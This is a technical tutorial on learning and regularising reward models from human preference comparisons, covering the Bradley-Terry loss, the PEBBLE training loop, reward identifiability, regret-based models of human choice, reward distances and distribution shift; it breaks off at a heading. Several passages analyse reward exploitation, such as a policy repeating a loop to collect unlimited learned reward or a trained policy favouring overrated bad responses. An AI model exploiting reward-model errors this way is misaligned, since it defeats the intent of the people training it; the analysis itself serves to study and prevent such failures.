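# Regularising reward models learned from human preference comparisons

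## How is a reward learned from comparisons, and what does it mean to regularise it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where a person can recognise success but would struggle to express it as a function of the robot's sensors. Their method was to show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which clip was better, and fit a reward function to the answers. This approach is called preference-based reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning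 from human feedback.

The fitted function, called a reward model, is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters ν. It predicts the reward for a given state and action. A reward model can fit every comparison in its training data and still lead the agent to behave badly. Regularising the model means adding something to the fitting procedure that makes this less likely.

### A walker that must stand and then walk

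*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) presents a set of simulated control tasks used for experiments in much of this literature. One of the robots is a two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane. At every time step, the agent receives the walker's state, 24 numbers describing its posture and motion, and responds with an action, six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions. It is normally a second neural network, with parameters θ, that gives probabilities over actions rather than a single choice.

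In the standing task, the reward at each step is higher when the torso is upright and above a minimum height. The walking task adds a component for forward speed. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and a test episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a perfect walker would score about 1,000.

The sum of rewards along a stretch of behaviour is the return. Most algorithms discount it, which means that they multiply the reward h steps ahead by γ^h, with γ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The policy value is the return that a policy can expect to earn:

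$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h\, r(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

The expectation averages over the randomness in the policy and in the environment. The subscript r matters because the value of a policy depends on the reward. Suppose a policy makes a walker lunge forward and fall on its face. The policy has a low value under the true reward, which is the reward assumed to lie behind the person's choices, but it could have any value under a reward model trained only on clips of upright walkers.

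In simulated tests, the "true reward" is by convention the benchmark's own reward. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a walker on the benchmark's hand-written reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 comparisons from a human, they got it to use both legs.

### From choices to numbers

A segment, written σ, is a short stretch of states and actions. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. A comparison is a pair of segments with a label y for the person's preference: y = 1 for the first, y = 0 for the second, and y = 0.5 for a tie.

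Fitting a reward to such labels requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write R_ν(σ) for the reward model's predictions summed over a segment. Then the predicted probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

$$P_\nu(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp R_\nu(\sigma^1)}{\exp R_\nu(\sigma^1) + \exp R_\nu(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[R_\nu(\sigma^1) - R_\nu(\sigma^2)\right]\right)}$$

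The log-odds of the preference equal the difference between the two summed rewards. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates who will win.

If the summed rewards for two segments are 3 and 2, the model predicts that a person would pick the first with probability exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)) ≈ 20.1 / 27.5 ≈ 0.73, or about three people in four.

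Training compares such predictions with the labels by means of the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the dataset D of comparisons:

$$L_{\text{fit}}(\nu) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)\sim D}\left[\,y \log P_\nu(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y)\log P_\nu(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if a person picks the first segment and −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if they pick the second. Labels that contradict the model therefore change it more. But a label that agrees with the model still widens the gap between the two rewards a little, however wide it already is, because a wider gap always makes the loss slightly smaller. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. When logistic regression can separate the data perfectly, its weights likewise grow without limit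 unless something constrains them.

The formula uses only the difference between the summed rewards, so sums of 13 and 12 also give 0.73. The general problem is that many rewards fit the same comparisons, and rewards that differ by a constant are the simplest case. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this case by rescaling the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before passing them to the policy.

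### The training loop

Reward learning and policy learning alternate. In the 2017 system, three processes ran at the same time: the policy acted in the environment and learned from the predicted rewards, people compared segments of its recent behaviour, and the reward model was fitted to all the labels collected so far. PEBBLE, the algorithm from Lee and colleagues, keeps this arrangement but changes how the agent starts and how it uses old experience. On the walker, PEBBLE runs as follows.

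1. The agent begins without any task reward. An untrained walker moves at random, and clips of random movement are hard for a person to judge. For the first 10,000 steps the agent therefore earns an artificial reward for novelty: the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state it has visited. This spreads its behaviour out and gives people something to compare.
2. The agent acts, and the algorithm stores each step in a memory called the replay buffer. Every 20,000 steps the algorithm draws pairs of segments, each 50 steps long. It can draw them at random, or it can favour pairs on which several reward models disagree, or pairs whose predicted preference is close to 0.5.
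3. A person, or a program that stands in for one, labels the pairs. With a total budget of 1,400 comparisons, the walker gets 140 per session.
4. The algorithm updates the reward model by minimising the cross-entropy loss on the accumulated labels. PEBBLE uses three small networks together and squashes their outputs into a fixed range.
5. Every step in the replay buffer still carries a reward from an older version of the model. The algorithm goes through the whole buffer and replaces these rewards with the new model's predictions.
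6. The policy trains on the relabelled experience with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that can learn from stored data. Then the process returns to step 2.

Step 5, relabelling, is the least obvious of these steps and contributed a good deal to the method's performance. Christiano and colleagues had chosen policy-learning algorithms that use only fresh experience, because these cope better with a reward that keeps changing, but such algorithms need a lot of new experience. Relabelling replaces the outdated rewards, so the agent can learn from its past experience again. Lee and colleagues found that relabelling significantly improved performance in a test on a four-legged robot.

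The policy produces the segments, and step 6 changes the policy, so the reward model then has to score behaviour it was not trained on. This is called distribution shift, and the loop partly counters it by returning to step 2.

The program that stands in for a person in step 3 is called a scripted teacher. It computes the true reward of both segments from the benchmark and prefers the one with the higher sum. This is fast and cheap, and the experimenter can use the true reward to measure how well the trained policy performs. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered a perfect teacher unrealistic, so *B-Pref*, their benchmark for preference-based methods, adds several flawed ones. One picks at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a third gives more weight to the end of a segment. Others skip pairs in which neither segment is good, or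 declare near-ties equal. PEBBLE and the older method both often did badly with the teachers that gave wrong labels.

*SPEAR* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, makes the more basic objection that a teacher with access to the true reward contradicts the purpose of the method, which is to work without a known reward. It instead uses vision-language models, which take both images and text, as labellers. The objection seems right about realism. A subtler limit is that scripted teachers choose by summed reward, sometimes with exactly the noise that the Bradley-Terry formula describes, so good results with them are no evidence that people choose this way.

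Current practice grew out of the methods of 2017 and 2021, and different fields have kept different parts of them. Robotics researchers still use much of the loop. *PrefO2O* (2026) starts from the same segments, summed rewards and cross-entropy loss, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which deals with teachers of uneven reliability, builds its method into the PEBBLE loop and tests it with B-Pref's simulated feedback. Between 2021 and these papers, researchers added better exploration, filters for noisy labels and queries closer to the current policy, as *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) recounts. Developers of language models keep the Bradley-Terry loss and drop most of the rest. In the recipe that *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) calls standard, the reward model gives one score to a complete response and trains on a fixed dataset. Some methods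 do without a reward model. *SP3O* (2026), for example, trains the policy directly from segment preferences, so it has no learned reward to regularise.

### Adding a second quantity to the loss

A regulariser is a term or constraint that reward learning includes besides the fit to the comparisons. As a loss to minimise:

$$L(\nu) = L_{\text{fit}}(\nu) + \lambda\,\Omega(\nu)$$

Here Ω is the quantity the designer wants to keep small besides the misfit, and λ is its weight. At λ = 0 only the comparisons affect the fit, and at very large λ they have almost no effect. A constraint serves the same purpose by setting a hard limit instead of adding a penalty. PEBBLE, for example, squashes the model's outputs so that the reward for a single step cannot exceed a ceiling.

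Suppose two reward models, A and B, both assign 3 and 2 to the segments in our one comparison. Each has a misfit of 0.31, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer either. They differ on behaviour that nobody compared: the current policy, which is the one the agent is following when the reward model is updated, has a value of 40 under A and 90 under B. If Ω is the current policy's value under the learned reward and λ = 0.01, the total losses are 0.71 for A and 1.21 for B, and training favours A. If the sign of the term is reversed, training favours B. The regulariser therefore has the most influence where the comparisons constrain the reward least, and its definition doesn't determine which sign is right.

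In this example the designer computes Ω from a policy. The policy can be the current one, or it can be the best-response policy, meaning the policy that is optimal for the learned reward in question. Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, proposed a term of this kind for robots, the expected return of the agent's policy under the reward being learned, and named it "agent preference". (The agent has no preferences in the ordinary sense. The term is a policy value.)

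Many other regularisers do not involve a policy. They act on the reward model's weights, the size of its outputs, the features inside the network, or how heavily training relies on the labels. Christiano and colleagues already used several of these. They penalised large weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In some tasks they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This turns a predicted preference P into 0.9P + 0.05, so our 0.73 becomes 0.71 and no prediction can exceed 0.95. A single careless answer can then add at most about 3 to the loss, whereas without the assumption it could add an unlimited amount. The assumption changes the misfit rather than adding a separate term, but it serves the same purpose.

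For the walker, a penalty on the reward model's weights is the same whether the robot is striding along or lying on its back, while a penalty on policy value changes with the robot's behaviour. The objective in *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) has a separate part for each kind of dependence. One part scores the behaviour of the best-response policy, and the other regularises the reward parameters alone.

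### Restraining the policy is a different thing

In work on language models, "regularisation" often refers to the other half of the loop. There the reward model is finished and stays fixed, and the designer restrains the policy that trains against it. Written as a loss for the policy parameters θ:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[r_\nu\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

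The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives the usual form, with its own weight β. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert presents such measures as protection against overoptimisation, which is training against a learned reward past the point where the true return stops rising and starts to fall.

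A reward regulariser acts on the reward model, while a KL penalty acts on the policy trained with it. If a reward model overrates lunging, a successful regulariser lowers the score for lunging. A KL penalty leaves that score unchanged and penalises the policy for moving towards lunging. A system can use both. PEBBLE's policy-learning algorithm, for instance, already includes a term that favours randomness in the policy's actions, which has no direct effect on the reward model's parameters.

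The name REBEL can cause the same confusion, because two unrelated methods share it. The robotics method of Chakraborty and colleagues regularises the reward. *REBEL* by Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) trains a policy for text or image generation on a given reward, so it adds no term to reward learning. For two responses to the same prompt, it fits the change in the policy's relative log-probabilities to the difference in their rewards.

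## Can comparisons reveal the true reward?

Whether comparisons can reveal the true reward depends on how much of it one wants back. "Recovering the reward" can mean four things, from the most demanding to the least:

- The same function. The learned reward equals the true reward for every state and action.
- The same ranking of policies. Of any two policies, the one with the higher value under the true reward also has the higher value under the learned reward.
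- The same optimal policies. The policies with the highest value under one reward are exactly those with the highest value under the other.
- Low regret. The policy trained on the learned reward earns nearly as much true reward as any policy could. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short.

Each item implies the next, but the last implication holds only if training finds an optimal policy for the learned reward. The reverse implications do not hold. A reward that is twice the true one is a different function, but it ranks all policies the same way. If two routes to work differ by a second, a reward that favours the slower one gives the wrong optimal policy but leads to almost no regret.

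A learned reward can have the right optimal policy but rank the other policies wrongly, which is more troublesome. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C, and a user who prefers them in that order. An agent that learns the order A, C, B still goes to A, so nobody notices the mistake. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a more common reason to care about the ranking. Practical algorithms often stop short of the optimum, so the order of good but suboptimal policies matters too.

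### A constant and a potential

Adding 0.1 to the walker's reward at every step adds 5 to each 50-step segment, so the predicted preferences stay the same. This is harmless for the walker because all its episodes last 1,000 steps, so every policy gains the same 100. However, a regulariser computed from policy value would change by 100 even though the fit to the comparisons would not.

Adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy when episodes can end early. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a grid in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward means the agent earns 1 point per step, so the best policy is to stay away from the goal for ever. Equal-length comparisons cannot distinguish these two rewards. Knox and colleagues suspect this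 is partly why so many researchers force their tasks to have a fixed length.

The constant belongs to a larger family of changes called potential shaping. Let the reward depend on the next state s' as well as on s and a, and pick any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. The shaped reward is r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Over a segment of L steps, the discounted sum of the added terms collapses:

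$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\right]+\left[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\right]+\dots=\gamma^L\Phi(s_L)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the two ends survive.

If two complete trajectories, each running from the start of an episode to its end, begin in the same state, they share the term −Φ(s₀), which cancels when they are compared. The final state's term also vanishes if terminal states have zero potential. (In an endless task, discounting shrinks this term to zero.) Comparisons of such trajectories therefore provide no information about Φ. Φ isn't needed to choose a policy either, because shaping changes the value of every policy by the same −Φ(s₀).

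Shaping also explains why adding a constant c to the reward at every step matters in some tasks but not others. In a discounted task that never ends, adding c is equivalent to shaping with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In a task that can end, this potential violates the requirement that terminal states have zero potential, so the constant can change the optimal policy.

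Shaping can change the predicted preference between short segments, though, because they can end in different states. For example, the walker might have a potential of 2 when upright and 0 when on the ground, with no discounting. In one segment it walks steadily, and in the other it starts upright and falls. Shaping doesn't change the summed reward for the steady walk but subtracts 2 from the sum for the fall. If the sums were 3 and 2, they become 3 and 0, and the predicted preference for the steady walk rises from 0.73 to 0.95. Segment comparisons therefore carry information about the potential, even though the optimal policy doesn't depend on it.

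The cancellation also requires the segment sums and the shaping to use the same discount. *SP3O* notes that most methods sum a segment's rewards without a discount. This leaves a small remainder in the sum, equal to (1 − γ) times each later potential.

### The exact result for comparisons

Skalse and colleagues asked what would remain unknown about the reward even if the learner had unlimited answers about every pair. They assumed that people judge by the return of what they see and that the discount is known. In the table, "noisy" means that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known amount of noise.

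| What people compare | What the answers leave open |
|---|---|
| Segments of any length, noisy | The reward of impossible transitions, and nothing else |
| Complete trajectories, noisy | Shaping with one common potential for all starting states; the reward of transitions the agent can never reach |
| Segments of any length, noise-free | Always positive scaling and impossible transitions; in some environments, any change to the step rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero |
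| Complete trajectories, noise-free | At least shaping with a common starting potential, positive scaling and unreachable transitions; the full list is unknown |
| Lotteries over complete trajectories, noise-free | Shaping with a common starting potential, positive scaling and unreachable transitions, and nothing else |

Noisy answers reveal more than perfect ones because the error rate depends on the size of the gap between the two segments' summed rewards. If a person picks the better segment 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1, and so is the gap. If the person never errs, the answers reveal only which sum is larger.

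How much this matters depends on whether the environment involves chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can play safe and get 0, or gamble, with an even chance of losing 10 or winning some positive amount. Whatever the prize, noise-free comparisons of outcomes rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing. But the gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the same answers fit two rewards with opposite optimal actions. A person could distinguish the two rewards by comparing the gamble itself with the safe option, which is a choice between lotteries (the last row of the table).

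Relating the table to the four senses of recovery requires knowing which changes to a reward preserve the ranking of policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) quotes an earlier result that two rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment if and only if they differ by shaping, positive scaling, and shifts of reward among the possible outcomes of an action that leave its expected reward unchanged. Everything that the noisy comparisons in the table leave open therefore preserves the ranking. Noise-free comparisons of outcomes may leave open changes that alter even which policies are optimal.

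This is encouraging for learning from comparisons, but real data fall well short of the assumptions. The strongest result in the table, for noisy segments, relies on questions that nobody asks in practice, such as whether a single step is better than an empty segment. With equal-length segments the constant remains undetermined, and Skalse and colleagues leave the general effect of length restrictions to future work. The results also require asking each question many times, whereas in PEBBLE the walker's entire budget is 1,400 answers. Skalse and colleagues also state that recovering cardinal information, meaning the sizes of gaps as opposed to their order, depends on the exact form of the noise. If people err in some other pattern, the learner will infer sizes that the data don't support.

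Comparisons don't constrain the reward for transitions that are impossible in the training environment. This gap seems harmless during training, but it can matter after deployment, when a change of environment may make those transitions possible.

### What do people judge by?

All of this assumes that people judge a segment by its summed reward. Knox and colleagues call this the partial-return model and think it is wrong. Suppose someone compares two segments from the earlier grid, where the reward is −1 per step. Each segment lasts two steps, but the agent walks towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. Both sum to −2, so the partial-return model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either. Most people would surely choose the one where the agent walks towards the goal.

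Their alternative is the regret model. Write V\*(s) for the highest value attainable from state s, and Q\*(s, a) for the value of taking action a there and behaving optimally afterwards. The difference A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) is the optimal advantage. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. A segment's regret adds up what its actions gave away:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]=-\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

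The regret model replaces the difference in summed reward with the difference in regret in the Bradley-Terry formula. In the grid, the walk towards the goal has regret 0 and the walk away has regret 4, because each wrong step adds one step and requires another to undo it. When each action has only one possible outcome and rewards are not discounted, a segment's regret is V\*(s₀) − [summed reward + V\*(s_L)]. So the regret model uses the values of the states where the segment began and ended, as well as its summed reward.

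Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based choices identify the reward in the third of the four senses, the same optimal policies. Only segments made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, the lowest possible. Unlimited comparisons of all segments of some length reveal which segments tie for the top rank. Together, those segments contain every optimal action in every state, which is enough to determine the optimal policies. The proof holds with or without noise.

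They give three contexts in which the same guarantee fails for partial return. The first is noise-free labels, as in the gamble. The second is tasks whose episodes vary in length, where adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. The third is single-step segments, which are usual for language models because one response counts as one step. Discounting has no effect on a single reward, so we cannot infer the discount factor from these comparisons, and different discount factors can call for different policies. This conflicts less with the results of Skalse and colleagues than it seems to, since their analysis assumes the discount factor is known and allows segments of any length.

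These proofs show which kind of answer would be more useful. To find out which kind people give, Knox and colleagues ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants learned to drive a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, +1 for a coin, −1 for a roadblock, and −1 or −2 for each step, depending on the road surface. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

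They gave each model the true reward, fitted a single scale factor, and measured the cross-entropy on held-out answers. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to favour the segment that had improved the van's position, which partial return cannot explain.

So regret fits better, but neither model fits very well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means it typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer the person chose, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin flip. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did, although regret usually kept a small lead. Partial return did this well only with a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected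 solely to improve its performance. Without that batch, it did worse than a random policy.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. This is doubtful for a van on a small grid, and much more so for a robot with six motors. Other researchers have looked for an intermediate model. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people add the reward so far to whatever reward they expect to follow. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which adopts this model, writes the total as the summed reward plus V(s_L), where V is the person's anticipated value of the final state. The expectation may be mistaken, but the 2024 paper claims that a learner can still infer the person's goals whatever the person believes. *SP3O* also uses an intermediate model, which assumes only that people understand how the environment responds to the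 policy they are evaluating. This is less than they would need to know to recognise optimal behaviour.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, is the nearest thing to a replication. It tested ways to change how people judge segments. When the screen displayed each segment's summed reward (its partial return) or its regret, answers moved towards the displayed quantity. Teaching people to compute one of the two also moved their answers towards it. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced answers significantly closer to partial return, but a question about better decision-making produced no significant shift towards regret.

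In one experiment, some participants learned a preference model in the delivery grid, and then all of them judged segments in an unfamiliar grid. The control group, which had learned neither model, fitted regret more closely than people trained in partial return fitted partial return. That supports the 2022 finding, but with ten people per group and the same style of task, it isn't strong independent evidence. More surprisingly, training people to follow partial return on the original grid made their answers fit that model better, but the rewards learned from those answers led to worse policies than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return. If they are right, people's answers can fit the assumed model better and still be less useful for learning the reward.

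### When the learned function is an advantage

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that if people judge by regret, systems built on summed reward have been learning an approximation of the optimal advantage function, A\*. Training fits a function whose sums over segments explain people's choices, and under the regret model that function is the optimal advantage. The policy is then trained as if this function were a reward.

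This is mostly less harmful than one might expect. A\*(s, a) is the expected value of r + γV\*(s') − V\*(s), which is the true reward shaped with the potential Φ = V\*. Shaping preserves the optimal policies, so a perfectly learned A\* works as a reward. It even makes learning easier, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. In simulations with regret-based answers, a standard algorithm learned faster from the approximate advantage than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues think this may explain why methods based on partial return work so well in practice even though the partial return model describes people so badly.

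Errors in the approximation cause problems when the learned advantage function is used as a reward. The highest true advantage in every state is zero, but the learned version may be a little above or below it, and equal-length comparisons don't determine its overall level. If some loop, a path that returns to its starting state, has a positive sum under the learned function, an agent that doesn't discount future reward can collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop forever, so it never finishes the task. If every loop has a negative sum, the agent will always try to finish, even when it shouldn't. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared using the learned function as a reward with taking the action of highest advantage. The results differed in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's sum predicted which method would do better in 73 of them.

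As a partial remedy, they also tested letting segments continue past the end of an episode, with extra steps in the terminal state that earn zero reward. This moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. They warn against concluding that partial return is safe, since an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode often remains.

### How close is close enough?

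Different reward functions can be equally good, so subtracting one from another is a poor way to compare them. Skalse and colleagues show this in their STARC paper with two examples. Multiplying a reward by a thousand produces a function that is far from the original but ranks all policies the same way. Negating a reward reverses the ranking, yet the two functions are almost identical if the reward's values are tiny.

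The EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues removes the irrelevant differences first. It begins by converting each reward to a standard form:

$$r_{\text{std}}(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')-m(s)+\gamma\left[m(s')-\bar m\right]$$

Here m(s) is the average reward for taking a random action in state s and landing in a random state, and m̄ is the average of m over random states. Raising the potential of s lowers both r(s, a, s') and m(s), so shaping cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions and reports the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). Using correlation removes the effect of scale. The distance is 0 if the rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated. Rewards that differ only in scale, shift or shaping have distance zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition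 Sparsity* (2025) explains that this makes EPIC a pseudometric, because a true metric allows distance zero only between identical functions.

What makes EPIC more than a tidy definition is its link to regret. If π is optimal for the learned reward r̂ and π\* for the true reward r, then

$$V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\lVert r\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(r,\hat r)$$

Here K measures how well the chosen transitions cover those the two optimal policies make. As the distance goes to zero, so does the regret. But the guarantee can be very loose, because with uniform coverage K may be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for a 10 × 10 grid with four moves.

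A practical difficulty is that computing the standard form requires evaluating the learned reward on random combinations of states, many of which are transitions that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that the model's values are inaccurate on these combinations because they lie outside its training data, and proposes a distance that accounts for the environment's dynamics.

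STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances that also uses the dynamics. One version replaces each reward by the expected value of r − V(s) + γV(s'), where V is the value of some fixed policy under that same reward, then divides by the overall size and measures the remaining difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below for all pairs of policies, whereas the EPIC bound covers only optimal ones. The worst-case regret from optimising the wrong reward is therefore small when the STARC distance is small and large when it is large. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance could give a lower bound in arbitrary environments, which is compatible with this result because STARC measures distance relative to one particular environment. Computing it requires knowing that environment's dynamics, and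 a small distance in the simulator may not carry over to the real robot.

All these distances require the true reward or a trusted substitute, so developers working outside benchmarks usually measure accuracy on held-out comparisons instead, which is a much weaker test. Accuracy depends only on which segment scores higher, so the gambling rewards with prizes of 9 and 11 both score 100% on noise-free labels about outcomes, and so do the grid rewards of −1 and +1 per step. Yet one reward in each pair leads to the wrong behaviour. Accuracy also detects errors only on the kind of behaviour in the test set, and a policy trained on the reward will behave differently.

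### What is left for a regulariser to do

When several rewards explain the comparisons equally well, which one is learned without a regulariser depends on accidents such as the network's starting weights. A regulariser makes the choice deliberate, but it adds no information about which reward is the true one. In the gamble, a penalty on large rewards would favour the prize of 9 whatever the person's true prize was, and the agent would play safe, which is the wrong decision if the true prize is 11.

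Only further information can settle such a case: an answer to a question about the gamble itself, comparisons of segments of different lengths, or the knowledge that nothing counts after an episode ends. A regulariser can express such knowledge if the designer has it, but otherwise it expresses a guess. A bad guess does little harm when the candidate rewards differ only by shaping or scale, since they all rank the policies alike, but when they rank policies differently, the guess determines what the agent does.

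## Why does a reward model fail on behaviour its own policy discovers?

In the PEBBLE loop, distribution shift arises in two ways.

The data go out of date between rounds of labelling. The walker's labels arrive in ten equal sessions, so even after the last session 90% of them come from earlier ones, when the walker fell over more often. The loss gives every label the same weight. A reward model of limited capacity may therefore be good at telling one kind of stumble from another, although the current policy now hardly stumbles.

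Within a round, the policy moves away from the labelled data. After each update of the reward model, the policy trains for thousands of steps before anyone labels new behaviour, and nobody labels any after the tenth session. Training pushes the policy towards behaviour with a high learned reward, which may be good or merely overrated by the model. Suppose the policy can choose among 100 equally good gaits, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the model will overrate the top-scoring gait by about 0.25.

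Language model developers who label a fixed dataset just once face only the shift within a round, but their single round lasts for all of training.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Write d_D(s, a) for the share of steps in the training data that have state s and action a, and d_π(s, a) for the same share when policy π acts. Let e(s, a) be the absolute error of the learned reward, after removing harmless differences such as a constant in a task of fixed length. The expected error under the policy is then

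$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[e]=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}\,d_D(s,a)\,e(s,a)\;\le\;C\;\mathbb{E}_{d_D}[e],\qquad C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}$$

The first step multiplies and divides by d_D. The second replaces every ratio of visit frequencies with the largest one, C. So the error under the policy is at most C times the error on the data.

Suppose the walker's reward model is right about everything except lunging, where it is off by 1. Lunges make up 1% of the data, so the average error is 0.01 per step. If the new policy lunges in 90% of its steps, lunges are 90 times as frequent as in the data, and the average error rises to 0.9 per step. Over an episode, the learned return can exceed the true return by 900, nearly as much as a perfect walker scores. If the policy reaches states that are absent from the data, C is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the error.

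Regret depends on errors in two places. Let π̂ be the optimal policy for the learned reward r̂, and π\* the optimal policy for the true reward r. Since π̂ is at least as good as π\* under r̂,

$$V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[V_r(\pi^*)-V_{\hat r}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[V_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)-V_r(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much the reward model underrates the best policy, and the second is how much it overrates the policy it trains. The model can be wrong about everything else without doing any harm.

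If the data cover every state and action, a small enough error guarantees low regret, because C is finite. On a 10 × 10 grid with four moves and uniform coverage, for example, C is at most 400. But no fixed level of error guarantees low regret for every dataset. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) cites a theoretical result by Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) that, under distribution shift, a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with large regret.

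A reward model can have a low average error on its training data and still make a bad policy optimal. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every state and action that some bad policy visits falls in a region that makes up 1% of the data. If the learned reward is 1 throughout that region and equals the true reward everywhere else, its average error on the data is at most 0.01. Yet the bad policy gets the maximum learned reward at every step, so it is optimal for the learned reward, however little true reward it gets. This can happen with any bad policy whose behaviour is rare in the data, and a complicated task has many such policies.

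A stronger KL penalty on the policy raises the average reward-model error needed to cause failure, but that error can still be small. In a one-step task such as answering a prompt, the best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the reward model's score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses is bad, with a true reward of 0, and the rest have a true reward of 1. If the reward model gives the bad responses 2 and scores the others correctly, its average error on the reference policy's responses is 0.002. With β = 0.1, the odds of a bad response rise by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, and the trained policy gives bad responses 96% of the time. With β = 1, it gives them only about 0.3% of the time. To cause the same failure at β = 1, the reward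 model would have to give the bad responses 11, for an average error of 0.011.

All this proves only that such rewards exist. Whether training actually produces them is an empirical matter.

### Misleading correlates

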